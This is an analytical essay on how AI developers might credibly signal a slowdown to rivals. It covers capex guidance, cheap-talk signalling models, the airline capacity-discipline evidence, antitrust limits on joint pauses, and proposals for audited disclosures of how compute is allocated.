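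Companies that spend more than they earn have to use up savings or borrow, and borrowing gives lenders and rating agencies more influence over them. Moody's estimated in July that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave had about $460 billion of direct debt. It considered the four largest very safe borrowers for the time being. Bond investors were already becoming less eager. An analysis on the website of the stock exchange operator Euronext found that they bid for nearly five times as many bonds as the large technology companies were selling in February, but less than twice as many by July. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had warned in June that disappointing returns could cause a sudden pullback in financing.

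Oracle was under the most pressure. S&P had downgraded it to one notch above junk in June. On October 28 Oracle told investors that its capex would fall in fiscal 2029, that free cash flow would exceed $30 billion that year, and that it would raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing before fiscal 2030. Its shares reportedly rose by more than 13% at one point that day.

Oracle's announcement resembles a multi-year commitment that would help show restraint. It gave investors targets they can check for years, and breaking it would be embarrassing. But Oracle was responding to worries about its debt and its dependence on OpenAI, and investors rewarded it handsomely for the promise. An AI developer in Oracle's position could make the same promise without caring about safety.

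A company's motive for cutting spending matters to its competitors because it affects how long the slowdown will last. A company that cut to please its shareholders will start buying chips again when they change their minds, which can happen quickly. Alphabet's investors rewarded one higher spending forecast and punished another less than three months later. For a decision about the next few months, the motive may not matter much, since the company will have fewer chips whatever its reason for cutting.

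Some executives can ignore their shareholders more easily than others. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half of the votes at their company. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses most of the board, so outside shareholders can't easily replace management. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder. Meta raised at least part of its guidance in July and October after the 6% fall in April, as one would expect of a company whose chief executive can't be voted out. But Amazon also held to its forecast, so a company doesn't need a controlling founder to resist investors for a few quarters.

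Voting control can both strengthen and weaken a spending cut as evidence of restraint. It makes investor pressure a less likely explanation for the cut, so a rival can put more weight on it. But it also gives management less reason to fear a fall in the share price, which makes it easier for an honest company to slow down and for a dishonest one to fake a slowdown. Voting control doesn't fully protect a company from a falling share price, because founders hold much of their wealth in the shares and employees receive part of their pay in them.

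### How far a cut should change a rival's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a competitor thinks there is a 5% chance that a company has decided to slow down. It also thinks that a company practicing restraint would cut its guidance 60% of the time, and that any other company would do so 15% of the time, because of late deliveries, accounting changes or investor pressure. After seeing a cut, it should put the chance of restraint at:

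(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 17%

A company that is slowing might be less likely to pay to cancel orders than to cut guidance, say 40%, but very few other companies would cancel, say 2%. The same calculation then gives a 51% probability that the company is slowing. The result is higher because the ratio between the two probabilities is 20 for the cancellation, compared with 4 for the guidance cut.

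The table adds two cases in which investors have strong views, and a competitor that starts out less skeptical. All the probabilities are illustrative.

| What the rival sees | Chance of seeing it under restraint | Chance otherwise | Belief, starting from 5% | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance cut | 60% | 15% | 17% | 50% |
| Guidance cut when investors want cuts | 60% | 30% | 10% | 33% |
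| Guidance cut when investors want growth | 40% | 5% | 30% | 67% |
| Paid cancellation | 40% | 2% | 51% | 83% |

In this example, twice as many companies cut spending for ordinary reasons when investors want less of it, and a cut barely changes the rival's view. When investors want growth, fewer companies cut, and some that would have liked to slow down don't, but a cut is more convincing to the rival.

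Even after seeing the paid cancellation, a skeptical competitor would be only about 50% sure that its rival is holding back. In the assurance game at the start, a company should slow only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival has slowed. To reach that threshold from 5%, it would need evidence 38 times as likely if the rival is holding back as if it isn't. It could not reach 38 by multiplying the ratios for the guidance cut and the cancellation, because a company that cancels large orders will usually lower its forecast as well, so multiplying would count much of the same evidence twice.

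Unchanged guidance is also informative, though only slightly. It lowers the estimate from 5% to 2.4%.

### Speaking to investors and rivals at once

A company can't easily tell its investors one thing about its plans and its competitors another, because both listen to the same earnings calls. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when speaking to both audiences at once makes a speaker more honest. In their model, the speaker knows which of two things is true and makes a claim that nobody can check and that doesn't itself affect the speaker's payoff. Each audience then acts on what it believes.

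For each audience, the model calculates how much the speaker gains if that audience believes the truth rather than the lie. A private claim is credible only if this gain is not negative in either of the two possible situations. In public, the speaker has to tell both audiences the same thing, so credibility depends only on the sum of their two gains in each situation.

The payoffs between rivals come from the assurance game. A company that is slowing gets 10 if its rival slows too and 0 if the rival races, so it gains 10 if the rival believes it and slows. A company that is racing gets 8 if its rival slows and 4 if the rival races, so it loses 4 by admitting that it is racing. Either company would therefore tell a rival in private that it was slowing, so the rival should ignore the claim. The table shows what happens when investors hear the claim too. In two rows, racing against a slowed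 rival is worth 12 instead of 8, so the racer gains 8 from deceiving its rival.

| What investors do | Gain from honesty if slowing (investors + rivals) | Gain from honesty if racing (investors + rivals) | Is the public claim credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish a slowdown | −6 + 10 = 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 | Yes |
| Punish a slowdown, but deceiving rivals is worth 8 | −6 + 10 = 4 | 6 − 8 = −2 | No |
| Reward a slowdown | 6 + 10 = 16 | −6 − 4 = −10 | No |
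| Reward accurate information | 5 + 10 = 15 | 5 − 4 = 1 | Yes |
| Reward accurate information, but deceiving rivals is worth 8 | 5 + 10 = 15 | 5 − 8 = −3 | No |

When investors punish a slowdown, the company is tempted to tell investors that it is racing and rivals that it is slowing. It can't do both in public, and in the top row the two temptations cancel out, which Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline. This works here because an honest company gains more from a joint slowdown than a racer gains from deception. A lower forecast is credible only if there is a difference of this kind.

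When investors reward a slowdown, a company in the AI race is tempted to falsely promise one to both its investors and its competitors. The large cloud companies were in roughly this position in the second half of 2026, so their competitors had little reason to believe a public promise to spend less.

In the last two rows, the company would be honest with investors if nobody else were listening, perhaps because they won't fund plans they don't understand. The investors can then keep it honest toward rivals too, which Farrell and Gibbons call one-sided discipline. But if deceiving rivals becomes valuable enough, the company will mislead everyone, and investors will lose information they would have had in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and give the example of a company that tells the capital market about its prospects while a potential competitor listens. For AI developers,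 the danger of subversion probably grows as the technology nears a point where a short lead could be decisive.

A 1994 model by Frank Gigler reaches a similar conclusion about financial disclosure. In the model, a company wants investors to think well of its prospects and a possible new competitor to think badly of them. Raghunandan (2015), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)*, explains that this tension makes the company's voluntary statements credible, so the threat of a competitor can lead it to disclose more. These statements are still cheap talk, and credible cheap talk is often imprecise. Farrell and Gibbons cite a model of the Federal Reserve in which the central bank can credibly give only a range for its plans. A company may give a capex range $10 billion wide for a similar reason.

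*Simultaneous Signaling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1987) gives a less encouraging result for a company whose competitor can see how it raises money. In many cases, the model's only reasonable outcomes are ones in which companies with good and bad prospects choose the same financing, so the competitor learns nothing from it. If AI developers behaved this way, companies that were racing and companies that were slowing down would issue the same kinds of bonds and shares.

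The two-state model also needs a third state, since a company might be racing, slowing for safety, or slowing because its customers have gone. Its investors would react very differently to the two kinds of slowdown. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) extended the model to three types of speaker and found cases where the speaker can communicate credibly in private but not in public. That can't happen with two types if the speaker has reason to be honest with each audience separately.

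In laboratory games, Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* found that adding another listener changed what speakers communicated, and that speakers passed on more information when the theory allowed for credible communication. The subjects faced much smaller stakes than a chief executive does, and their payoffs were fixed in advance. An AI company has to guess how its investors will respond, and in 2026 their response changed from one set of earnings results to the next.

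A company may also prefer to reveal nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion, each of whom will stay as long as they have a fair chance of getting it. Telling the truth would drive one of them away, so the boss keeps quiet. An AI company can do something similar with vague language. When Microsoft said in 2025 that it might "strategically pace" its infrastructure, investors could take this as prudence and competitors could hope it meant restraint, so Microsoft did not have to disappoint either group.

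## Earnings calls as a way to coordinate cuts: the airline evidence and antitrust law

In the 2000s and 2010s, US airline executives often told investors that they were practicing "capacity discipline", which meant limiting the number of seats they flew. Investors could take this as a promise of fuller planes and higher profits. Other airlines could hear it too, and if they all held back, fares would rise. The airlines are probably the best-documented case of competitors who may have cut back together after speaking to investors.

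### The airline study

For *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2021) collected transcripts of 520 earnings calls that 11 US airlines held between late 2002 and 2016. They counted a call as discussing capacity discipline if executives used that phrase. To catch other wordings, they used software to find 248 transcripts in which "capacity" appeared together with "demand" or "GDP". All three economists read these and counted the 105 that they all agreed discussed capacity discipline.

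Some of the statements came close to an offer to coordinate cuts. In 2008 Alaska Airlines said that high fuel prices called for "a proportionate reduction in capacity across all carriers in any given market". The airline said it would make some cuts, see how competitors responded, and restore the capacity if its competitive position weakened.

The older national airlines, such as American, Delta and United, discussed capacity discipline in 41% of their calls. Southwest did so in only 7%. The study therefore looked at what happened when these older airlines, known as legacy carriers, all spoke. It used monthly data on seats between pairs of airports from 2003 to 2016, and in simplified form its model was:

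log(seats) = *β* × *T* + controls

*T* is 1 if at least two legacy carriers served the route and all of them had discussed capacity discipline on their latest calls, and 0 otherwise. The model controls for the airline's usual number of seats on the route, its overall changes that quarter, and trends at both airports. If Delta and United discussed capacity discipline one quarter and American did not, *T* would be 1 on a route that only Delta and United flew and 0 on a route that Delta shared with American. The model could then compare Delta's seats on the two routes in the same months.

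When all the legacy carriers on a route had spoken, airlines offered an average of 2.02% fewer seats over the next three months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8% to 3.2%. For a legacy carrier on an average route, that was about 240 seats a month, or one or two flights. The reduction was 1.50% in a stricter version that compared only periods when an airline faced the same competitors on a route. Average fares were about 0.6% higher, though this estimate is less certain.

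Executives might simply have been telling investors about their own plans. In that case, an airline's seats should have fallen whenever it spoke, whatever its competitors said. Or airlines might have been sharing honest forecasts of weak demand, in which case an airline that kept quiet should still have cut when its competitors all spoke. The study found neither:

| Which legacy carriers on the route spoke | Change in seats |
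|---|---|
| All of them | Down 2.0% |
| Only the airline itself | Up 1.7% |
| All but one | No clear change |
| All except the airline itself | No clear change |
| The only airline on the route | No clear change, or up 2.6% in a wider sample |

Aryal and colleagues also tested words that tended to appear in the same calls, such as "slow" and "weakness". None of them predicted fewer seats, and including them barely changed the main estimate.

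### Reasons to doubt that the talk caused the cuts

Airlines chose when to talk about capacity discipline, so something else could have led them both to talk and to cut. For this reason, Aryal and colleagues warned against treating their estimates as proof of collusion. One of their own tests is also a little worrying, because airlines offered about 0.7% more seats in the month before all the carriers on a route had spoken, when there should have been no difference. The increase was statistically significant, and part of the later fall could have been a return to normal. They still considered the model's assumptions reasonable.

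The model also removes the airline's overall change each quarter, so it measures seats on a route relative to the airline's other routes. If Delta had moved planes from routes it shared with disciplined competitors to other routes, the model would have shown a cut even if Delta's total number of seats stayed the same. The increase on routes where only one carrier had spoken is consistent with some movement of this kind.

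The result also depends on how the economists defined a route. The effect disappeared when they grouped all the airports in each city, as antitrust practitioners usually do. It came back, at 1.85%, when they excluded New York and Washington, the only two cities in the data with three airports. In the stricter version without those cities, it was only 0.9% and not clearly different from zero.

Earlier drafts had somewhat different results. *Public Communication and Collusion in the Airline Industry* (2018) estimated the reduction at 1.13% to 1.45%. The University of Virginia reported that a working paper had found the largest cuts in smaller markets, at 4.21%, while the 2021 version found a clear effect only in large markets.

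After the press reported a government investigation in July 2015, the effect vanished. If anything, carriers offered more seats when all of them had spoken. We'd expect this if publicity had ended a tacit arrangement, but the data cover little more than a year after the report.

The study gives good reason to suspect that the airlines were doing more than informing investors, but the effect was small. A 2% cut in quarterly capex of $50 billion would be $1 billion, well within the usual forecast error of about 10%. If AI companies coordinated only as much as the airlines may have, rivals could not detect it from the companies' accounts.

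### Why airlines could respond to one another

Airlines could check on each other and retaliate quickly. They publish their schedules, and the government publishes data on the seats they fly. Aryal and colleagues noted that court records from an older case against American describe airlines deciding within days to add or remove flights and making the change two to three weeks later. Airlines that compete on many of the same routes can also punish a competitor's expansion on one route by adding flights on another.

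| | Airlines | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| What rivals can see | Schedules, and later the seats flown | Capex and commitments each quarter, but seldom how the company uses its chips |
| Time needed to cut or expand | Weeks | Days to move chips between research and customers, about half a year for large chip purchases, one to two years for an ordinary data center |
| Where they compete | Many separate routes | A few large markets, where some also supply each other |
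| What a joint cut gains them | Higher fares almost at once | Lower spending and, if it works, less risk |
| What a cheater gains | Extra passengers until rivals respond | Possibly a lasting lead |

An AI company can restrain its research quickly, but rivals can't see that. They can see it build fewer data centers, but only long after it decides to. When an airline cut capacity, its rivals could see the cut within a few months, and the airline could reverse it in the same time.

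The delay matters because it determines how long a company can cheat. In the earlier game, suppose racing against a slowed rival is worth 12 each quarter, slowing together is worth 10, and racing each other is worth 4. A company that cheats gets 12 until its rival notices and starts racing too, and 4 from then on. If the rival takes *L* quarters to notice, and the company gives each quarter *w* times the weight of the one before, it should hold back only if:

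10 ≥ 12(1 − *w*ᴸ) + 4*w*ᴸ, which simplifies to *w*ᴸ ≥ ¼

If rivals notice after one quarter, *w* has to be at least 0.25, which almost any company would satisfy. If they take two years, it has to be at least 0.84. A company that saw a 20% chance each quarter of the race being decided might well fall below 0.84.

Companies can sometimes coordinate despite poor visibility. Aryal and colleagues cite models by the economists Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna in which cheap talk helps companies collude when they can observe each other only imperfectly. But the companies in those models check what their competitors say against what they see. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", so AI companies would have little to check their competitors' statements against.

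In September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace on the same day. Only Microsoft lowered its forecast in the next round of capex guidance. The companies had already ordered much of what they would receive that year, so this was a weaker test than the airline case of whether public statements lead to joint cuts.

### When a statement becomes an invitation to collude

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. A company that sees a competitor cut back and independently decides to do the same has made no agreement and breaks no law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, can also act against invitations to collude that nobody accepted. It treats them as unfair methods of competition, which Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits.

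Valassis made one such invitation on an earnings call. It published booklets of coupons for newspapers to insert, and its only competitor was News America. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006), Valassis settled charges that it had invited News America to collude. On the call, Valassis offered to stop competing for News America's customers if News America left Valassis's customers alone. It said that it wanted to restore a price of $6.00 a page per thousand booklets, and that the price war would otherwise resume. The FTC alleged that Valassis had no legitimate business purpose for saying this.

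The truck rental company U-Haul was less precise on its February 2008 call. According to the FTC (2010), its chief executive knew that its competitor Budget would be monitoring the call. The FTC said he suggested that U-Haul would raise its rates and keep them up as long as Budget did not take market share by undercutting it, and added that Budget's rates could stay 3% to 5% lower. U-Haul settled in 2010. Three FTC commissioners stressed that this was an invitation-to-collude case, not a conspiracy case under the Sherman Act.

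Both cases were about prices, but an invitation to cut output can also be illegal. The FTC's analysis of the U-Haul settlement cites its 1998 case against Stone Container, which made the heavy paper used in cardboard boxes. Stone had temporarily shut its own mills and bought competitors' excess stock to try to get them to support a price increase.

The FTC says it acts against offers to coordinate even when nobody accepts, because outsiders often can't tell whether a competitor has accepted and because an offer may help companies coordinate anyway by revealing what one of them wants. According to JD Supra's summary of this reasoning, the FTC also wants to deter conduct that serves no legitimate purpose.

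These cases ended in settlements, so no court had to decide whether the FTC was right. The penalties were also light. The orders mainly barred the companies from repeating the conduct, and private parties can't sue under the FTC Act.

### What became of the airline cases

In July 2015 the Washington Post reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether American, Delta, Southwest and United had colluded to limit seats. The department had asked for their communications with each other, with analysts and with large shareholders, going back to January 2010. It is not known to have brought charges.

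Passengers sued the same four airlines, alleging a conspiracy from January 2009 to mid-2015. American agreed to pay $45 million and Southwest $15 million, and the court approved both settlements in 2019. Delta and United continued to contest the case. Delta said it had always set its capacity independently, based on demand, and United called its own conduct "perfectly rational Economics 101", according to Insurance Journal (2023).

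That defense relies on the rule that companies may copy each other if each decides independently. To overcome the defense, plaintiffs need evidence that points to an agreement, such as cuts that would have made no sense unless competitors cut too. In September 2023 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly refused to dismiss the claims in *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2023). She found "a fair amount of circumstantial evidence" of a conspiracy and said the airlines had engaged "admittedly and openly" in capacity discipline, Courthouse News reported. The ruling allowed the case to go to trial but did not find that the airlines had colluded. Two years later she denied Delta and United permission for an immediate appeal, according to MLex's *United, Delta denied quick appeal in US price-fixing case over domestic airfare* (2025).

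Ten years after passengers first sued, nobody had established whether the airlines broke the law. A general counsel at an AI company would probably worry about such long, unresolved litigation at least as much as about losing a case.

### "We will slow if others do"

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" if it could verify that its leading competitors were doing the same. Anthropic was private then, but now that it is listed, an executive could say the same thing on an earnings call.

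An FTC case against the statement would probably be weak. Like Valassis's offer, the statement depends on what competitors do, but it doesn't name a competitor, a level of computing or a date. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause would still have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. The statement also appeared in an essay for policymakers and the public that had an evident purpose other than raising prices.

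The table applies the same considerations to other statements a company might make. Its assessments are tentative because courts have not ruled on statements like these from AI developers.

| Statement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "Our capex will fall next year." | Low risk if the company decided alone |
| "We won't train a larger model until this one passes our safety tests." | Low risk, because the condition doesn't involve competitors |
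| "Congress should make every developer slow down." | Generally protected as an appeal to the government |
| "We would slow down if others verifiably did." | Uncertain, but there are no terms to accept |
| "We will freeze our training compute if Google and OpenAI do, and resume if they don't." | Much riskier, because it names competitors and terms, as Valassis did |
| A signed agreement to slow down | Possibly illegal whatever the motive |

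A listed company could argue that its investors need to know about a slowdown because it would affect revenue. This is a good reason to announce the slowdown and its likely cost, but a weaker reason to state what each competitor would have to do in return.

The legally safest statement is therefore a unilateral one, such as a multi-year spending ceiling. But a company in an assurance game wants to slow only if its rivals do, and a unilateral promise leaves out that condition. It could instead announce a six-month slowdown and decide after each round of earnings whether to extend it. Its competitors would probably infer that the extension depends on whether they slow too. This should be legal if each company decided independently, but from outside it would look much like what passengers accused the airlines of doing.

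### Whether a safety motive helps

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) considers what would happen if AI companies went beyond statements and agreed to pause. Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. But courts ordinarily treat agreements to limit output as illegal per se, without considering the justification. An agreement to stop developing and releasing models could fall into this category.

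Felstead also describes a dilemma for anyone designing a pause. Commitments, duties to notify each other, verification and penalties for defecting would make a pause more effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that there was an agreement and what its terms were. He thinks a scheme in which each developer contracts separately with a common auditor would be easier to defend. Even then, one company's failed safety test would restrict another company's output.

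Under the rule of reason, a safety motive might still not count as a defense. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' association defended its ethical code's ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under this reasoning, Congress has already decided that competition is good, so companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition in their industry is too dangerous.

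The argument for treating AI differently is that the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not customers of any AI company. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient toward monitored pauses triggered by a failed test. The per se rule also has exceptions. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because teams must agree on some things to hold games at all, though the college association still lost. AI developers would find this exception hard to use, since they already sell models without any such agreement.

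A court would also have reason to suspect the motive, because even a sincere safety explanation could serve as cover for a cartel. A joint slowdown would save a lot of money for companies that were spending more cash than they brought in, as Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were in late 2026, and might let them charge more for scarce computing.

Felstead points out that even if the Justice Department and the FTC decided not to sue, state attorneys general still could, and private plaintiffs could seek three times their losses. The voluntary safety accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump would not by itself protect them from such suits.

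### Proposals for antitrust relief

Lawyers and policy groups began proposing antitrust changes before the industry called for pacing. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial collaborations. In Lawfare in March 2026, he suggested that Congress create safe harbors for safety work or copy the existing antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information.

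In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department asked for public comments on new guidance for collaborations between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favors free markets, asked them to include clear safe harbors for AI safety and security. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, also thought collaboration could be good for competition in AI, but its standard was whether a collaboration would harm consumers by helping companies restrict output, fix prices, exclude competitors or suppress innovation. Sharing safety test results should meet that standard, but a joint slowdown in developing new models might well not.

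On July 23, 2026, members of both chambers of Congress introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would create a narrower antitrust exemption. The House version had five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation. The bill's stated purpose concerns sharing information about the risks of frontier models, and its definitions cover the theft of models and attempts to replicate them through systematic querying, so it probably would not protect an agreement to slow down.

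Some supporters of antitrust relief want it to help American companies stay ahead. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that Chinese laboratories are reducing the US lead by copying the capabilities of American models, and that the American companies are not working together to stop them. Congress could grant relief for that purpose without making the companies any freer to slow down together.

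Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He also thinks this solution is the least likely to happen soon. The law would bind only companies in its jurisdiction, so American developers would still need other evidence about what Chinese laboratories were doing.

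## Reporting compute use in audited filings

Under antitrust law, the safest way for a company to slow down is to decide on its own, but it then has to convince its rivals that it has slowed. The most useful evidence would be the share of its computing used to make its models more capable. Capex figures don't show that share, and no US financial reporting rule requires companies to disclose it. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed that AI companies publish the figure regularly and have an outside auditor check it. They also want companies to move quickly to reporting it in a channel where they would be liable for errors, such as their financial disclosures.

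### How the reports would work

Dean and Larsen call these reports Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it and how many chip-hours it used. For research jobs, the log would also cover the code and datasets. The company would then convert hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and use AI and human reviewers to separate work that improves capabilities from other work.

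The company might publish the results every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and a list of discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 of the projects it had classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random with odds proportional to the computing each used. If 10% of the computing classed this way were really going to capabilities work, the sample would have a 96% chance of including some of that work, though someone would still have to recognize it from its description. If only 2% were, the chance would be 45%.

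Dean and Larsen give two example disclosures, in percent of a company's computing:

| Use | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64 | 19 |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4 | 11 |
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Checking for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

They put the totals for capabilities slightly higher, at 66% and 20%, apparently because they add customer use that the company later trains on.

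Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is the runaway progress that might follow if AI took over AI research. They think a year is probably too short to prevent a disaster and should be used to establish a more durable policy.

A cap on the share of computing used for capabilities also gets looser as the company grows. Suppose a company used 66% of its computing for capabilities before a 15% cap. If its total computing triples every year, roughly as OpenAI's spending on computing has, 15% of the total will exceed the original amount after about 16 months. At Anthropic's fourfold growth, it will take about 13 months. The example disclosures give only shares, so rivals would also need to know the company's total computing.

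Rivals should also pay more attention to the capabilities share of a laboratory's computing than to the safety share. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modeled a laboratory that divides its computing among capabilities research, safety research and customers. When the laboratory moved computing from customers to safety research, the chance of catastrophe fell, from 75% to 51% in one version of the model, but the laboratory reached each new capability on the same date as before.

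Anthropic already publishes some of these figures. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D computing from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In Dean and Larsen's examples, the comparable figure is about 6% without pacing and 37% with it. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations monitor its figures. But one week may not be typical, and Anthropic could stop publishing at any time.

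### What a company would risk by misreporting

Dean and Larsen would start with the framework that companies publish under SB 53, a 2025 California law that makes large AI developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than that, but a developer needs only one model above the threshold to meet the compute condition.

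SB 53 does not require companies to disclose how they use their compute, so they would be adding the figures voluntarily. A company that then made a materially false statement about complying with its framework could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic averaged in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. SB 53's main advantage is that it applies to private companies such as OpenAI.

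A false figure in a 10-K or 10-Q would expose the company to several more kinds of liability. Congress and the SEC designed these rules to protect investors, and each has gaps when the figure is about chips.

| Source of liability | Would it cover a compute figure? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' certification | Partly. They certify that they know of no material misstatement anywhere in the report | The certification that carries criminal penalties mainly concerns the company's finances |
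| Antifraud rules | Yes, if the figure matters to investors | Investors must generally show intent or recklessness, and a loss |
| Prospectus liability | Yes, if the figure is in the prospectus or a report it incorporates | It applies only when the company sells registered securities |
| Financial audit | Only if the figure is in the audited accounts or notes | The auditor merely reads the rest of the annual report for inconsistencies |

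The SEC's main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, can also apply to a blog post if investors would rely on it, so moving the compute figure into a filing would change little under that rule. The rule applies only if the figure is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. At Anthropic it probably would be, since future revenue depends on better models. At Microsoft, a shift of a few percentage points might not matter to investors even if it mattered a lot to a competitor.

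A company that falsely claimed to be slowing down might also owe its investors very little, because its shares could rise when the truth came out if investors wanted growth. Investors who had sold too cheaply could sue, but those who had kept their shares would have lost nothing. The rivals it had deceived could not sue under the rule unless they had traded the shares themselves. The SEC can bring a case without showing that anyone lost money, so the threat of legal action would depend heavily on how willing the SEC was to pursue it.

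Investors generally can't sue under Rule 10b-5 over silence alone. In 2024, in a case against Macquarie Infrastructure, the Supreme Court held that they can sue over an omission only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A company could therefore stop publishing an unflattering figure unless a rule required its disclosure. Dean and Larsen worry most about loopholes such as moving work outside the company, and they recommend that companies explicitly deny using them. A denial would give the SEC and investors a specific statement to challenge.

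Prospectus liability, which doesn't require intent, can also apply after the IPO. After a year of filing, a company can usually sell new shares with a short prospectus that incorporates its annual and quarterly reports, so the liability would extend to a false compute figure in those reports. But courts are more lenient with opinions than with facts. A company that presented its capabilities share as a judgment would mainly have to show that it believed the figure and had not hidden important facts about how it was calculated.

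Oil companies already report a physical quantity that depends partly on judgment. The SEC requires them to disclose their proved reserves, the oil and gas they can be reasonably certain of recovering at a profit. These figures are normally unaudited. In 2004 Shell admitted that it had overstated its reserves, cut the reported figure by about 23%, and paid the SEC $120 million to settle the case. So the SEC can punish a company for a false figure that isn't an amount of money. But Shell had misled investors for years by then, and an AI developer racing its competitors might need a false compute figure to go undetected for only months.

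Dean and Larsen expect that a reporting requirement would make chief executives and boards check their own companies more carefully, for fear of signing something false. This may be the most useful effect of certification. Certification would do less against a conspiracy hidden from the leadership, because an executive who believed the figure would not have knowingly certified a false one.

### What existing rules already offer

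A new accounting standard, ASU 2024-03, will make developers' research costs easier to interpret. It requires public companies to include an audited note that breaks down the main expense lines in their income statements into categories such as employee pay and depreciation. For companies that use the calendar year, it first applies to the 2027 annual report, published in early 2028, and then to quarterly reports.

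The note would show how much of Anthropic's research expense is employee pay, which outsiders currently have to estimate. Most of the rest would be computing, but the standard has no category for rented computing, and a company only has to describe the remainder in words. The standard also does not separate safety research from capabilities research.

Segment reporting could reveal more. Companies divide their business into segments and, since 2024, have had to disclose the significant segment expenses that they regularly report to their top decision-maker, even if they have only one segment. If Anthropic's chief executive regularly received a cost breakdown that listed capabilities computing separately, Anthropic might have to publish that cost in its audited notes. But the company decides what goes into its internal reports and could combine that cost with others.

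Alphabet has reported the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", which also include philanthropy, corporate overheads and some legal fines. A rival could not tell from that total whether Google DeepMind had slowed down.

Financial reports may also become less frequent. In September 2025 President Trump called for companies to report every six months instead of every quarter, and SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the agency would propose a change. The large technology companies were still reporting quarterly in October 2026. With half-yearly reports, a rival might have to wait until month 7 to see a change in purchase commitments that it could have seen in month 4 with quarterly reports. In the earlier game, if a cheat goes unnoticed for two quarters instead of one, a company must give each future quarter a weight of at least 0.5, instead of 0.25, for restraint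 to be worthwhile.

Dean and Larsen want figures every two weeks, so even quarterly reports are too slow for them. A company could publish the figures on Form 8-K, which it uses for news between quarterly reports, but executives don't certify that form. The company could also "furnish" the information instead of filing it, which carries less liability. A practical compromise would be to publish unaudited figures every two weeks and certify the quarter's average in the 10-Q.

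### Deciding what counts as capabilities work

An auditor can check a reported compute figure only against a definition that others would apply in the same way. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, list three requirements for such a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, companies should not be able to escape it by relabeling their work, and experts should mostly agree on how to apply it.

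The simplest definition that meets all three would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety research and serving customers. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI. They would also largely ignore activities that use little compute. If auditors found the definition too hard to apply, its exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development could be dropped.

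Counting hard-to-classify computing as capabilities work is useful to a rival, who mostly needs to know the largest share that could be going to capabilities. An honest company would like it less, because if 10% of its computing is hard to classify and its true share is 20%, it might have to report 30%. Companies would need to agree on one definition and keep it, or a company could report a slowdown by changing its categories. The SEC already expects companies that publish performance measures to define them and explain any changes in how they calculate them.

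### Computing the auditor can't see

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) divides verification into two tasks for auditors: checking that the computing they can see is used as the company says, and ruling out prohibited work on computing they can't see. He argues that nearly every plan for pacing AI, including those that only delay training runs, needs both checks because a company could otherwise break the rules on hidden machines.

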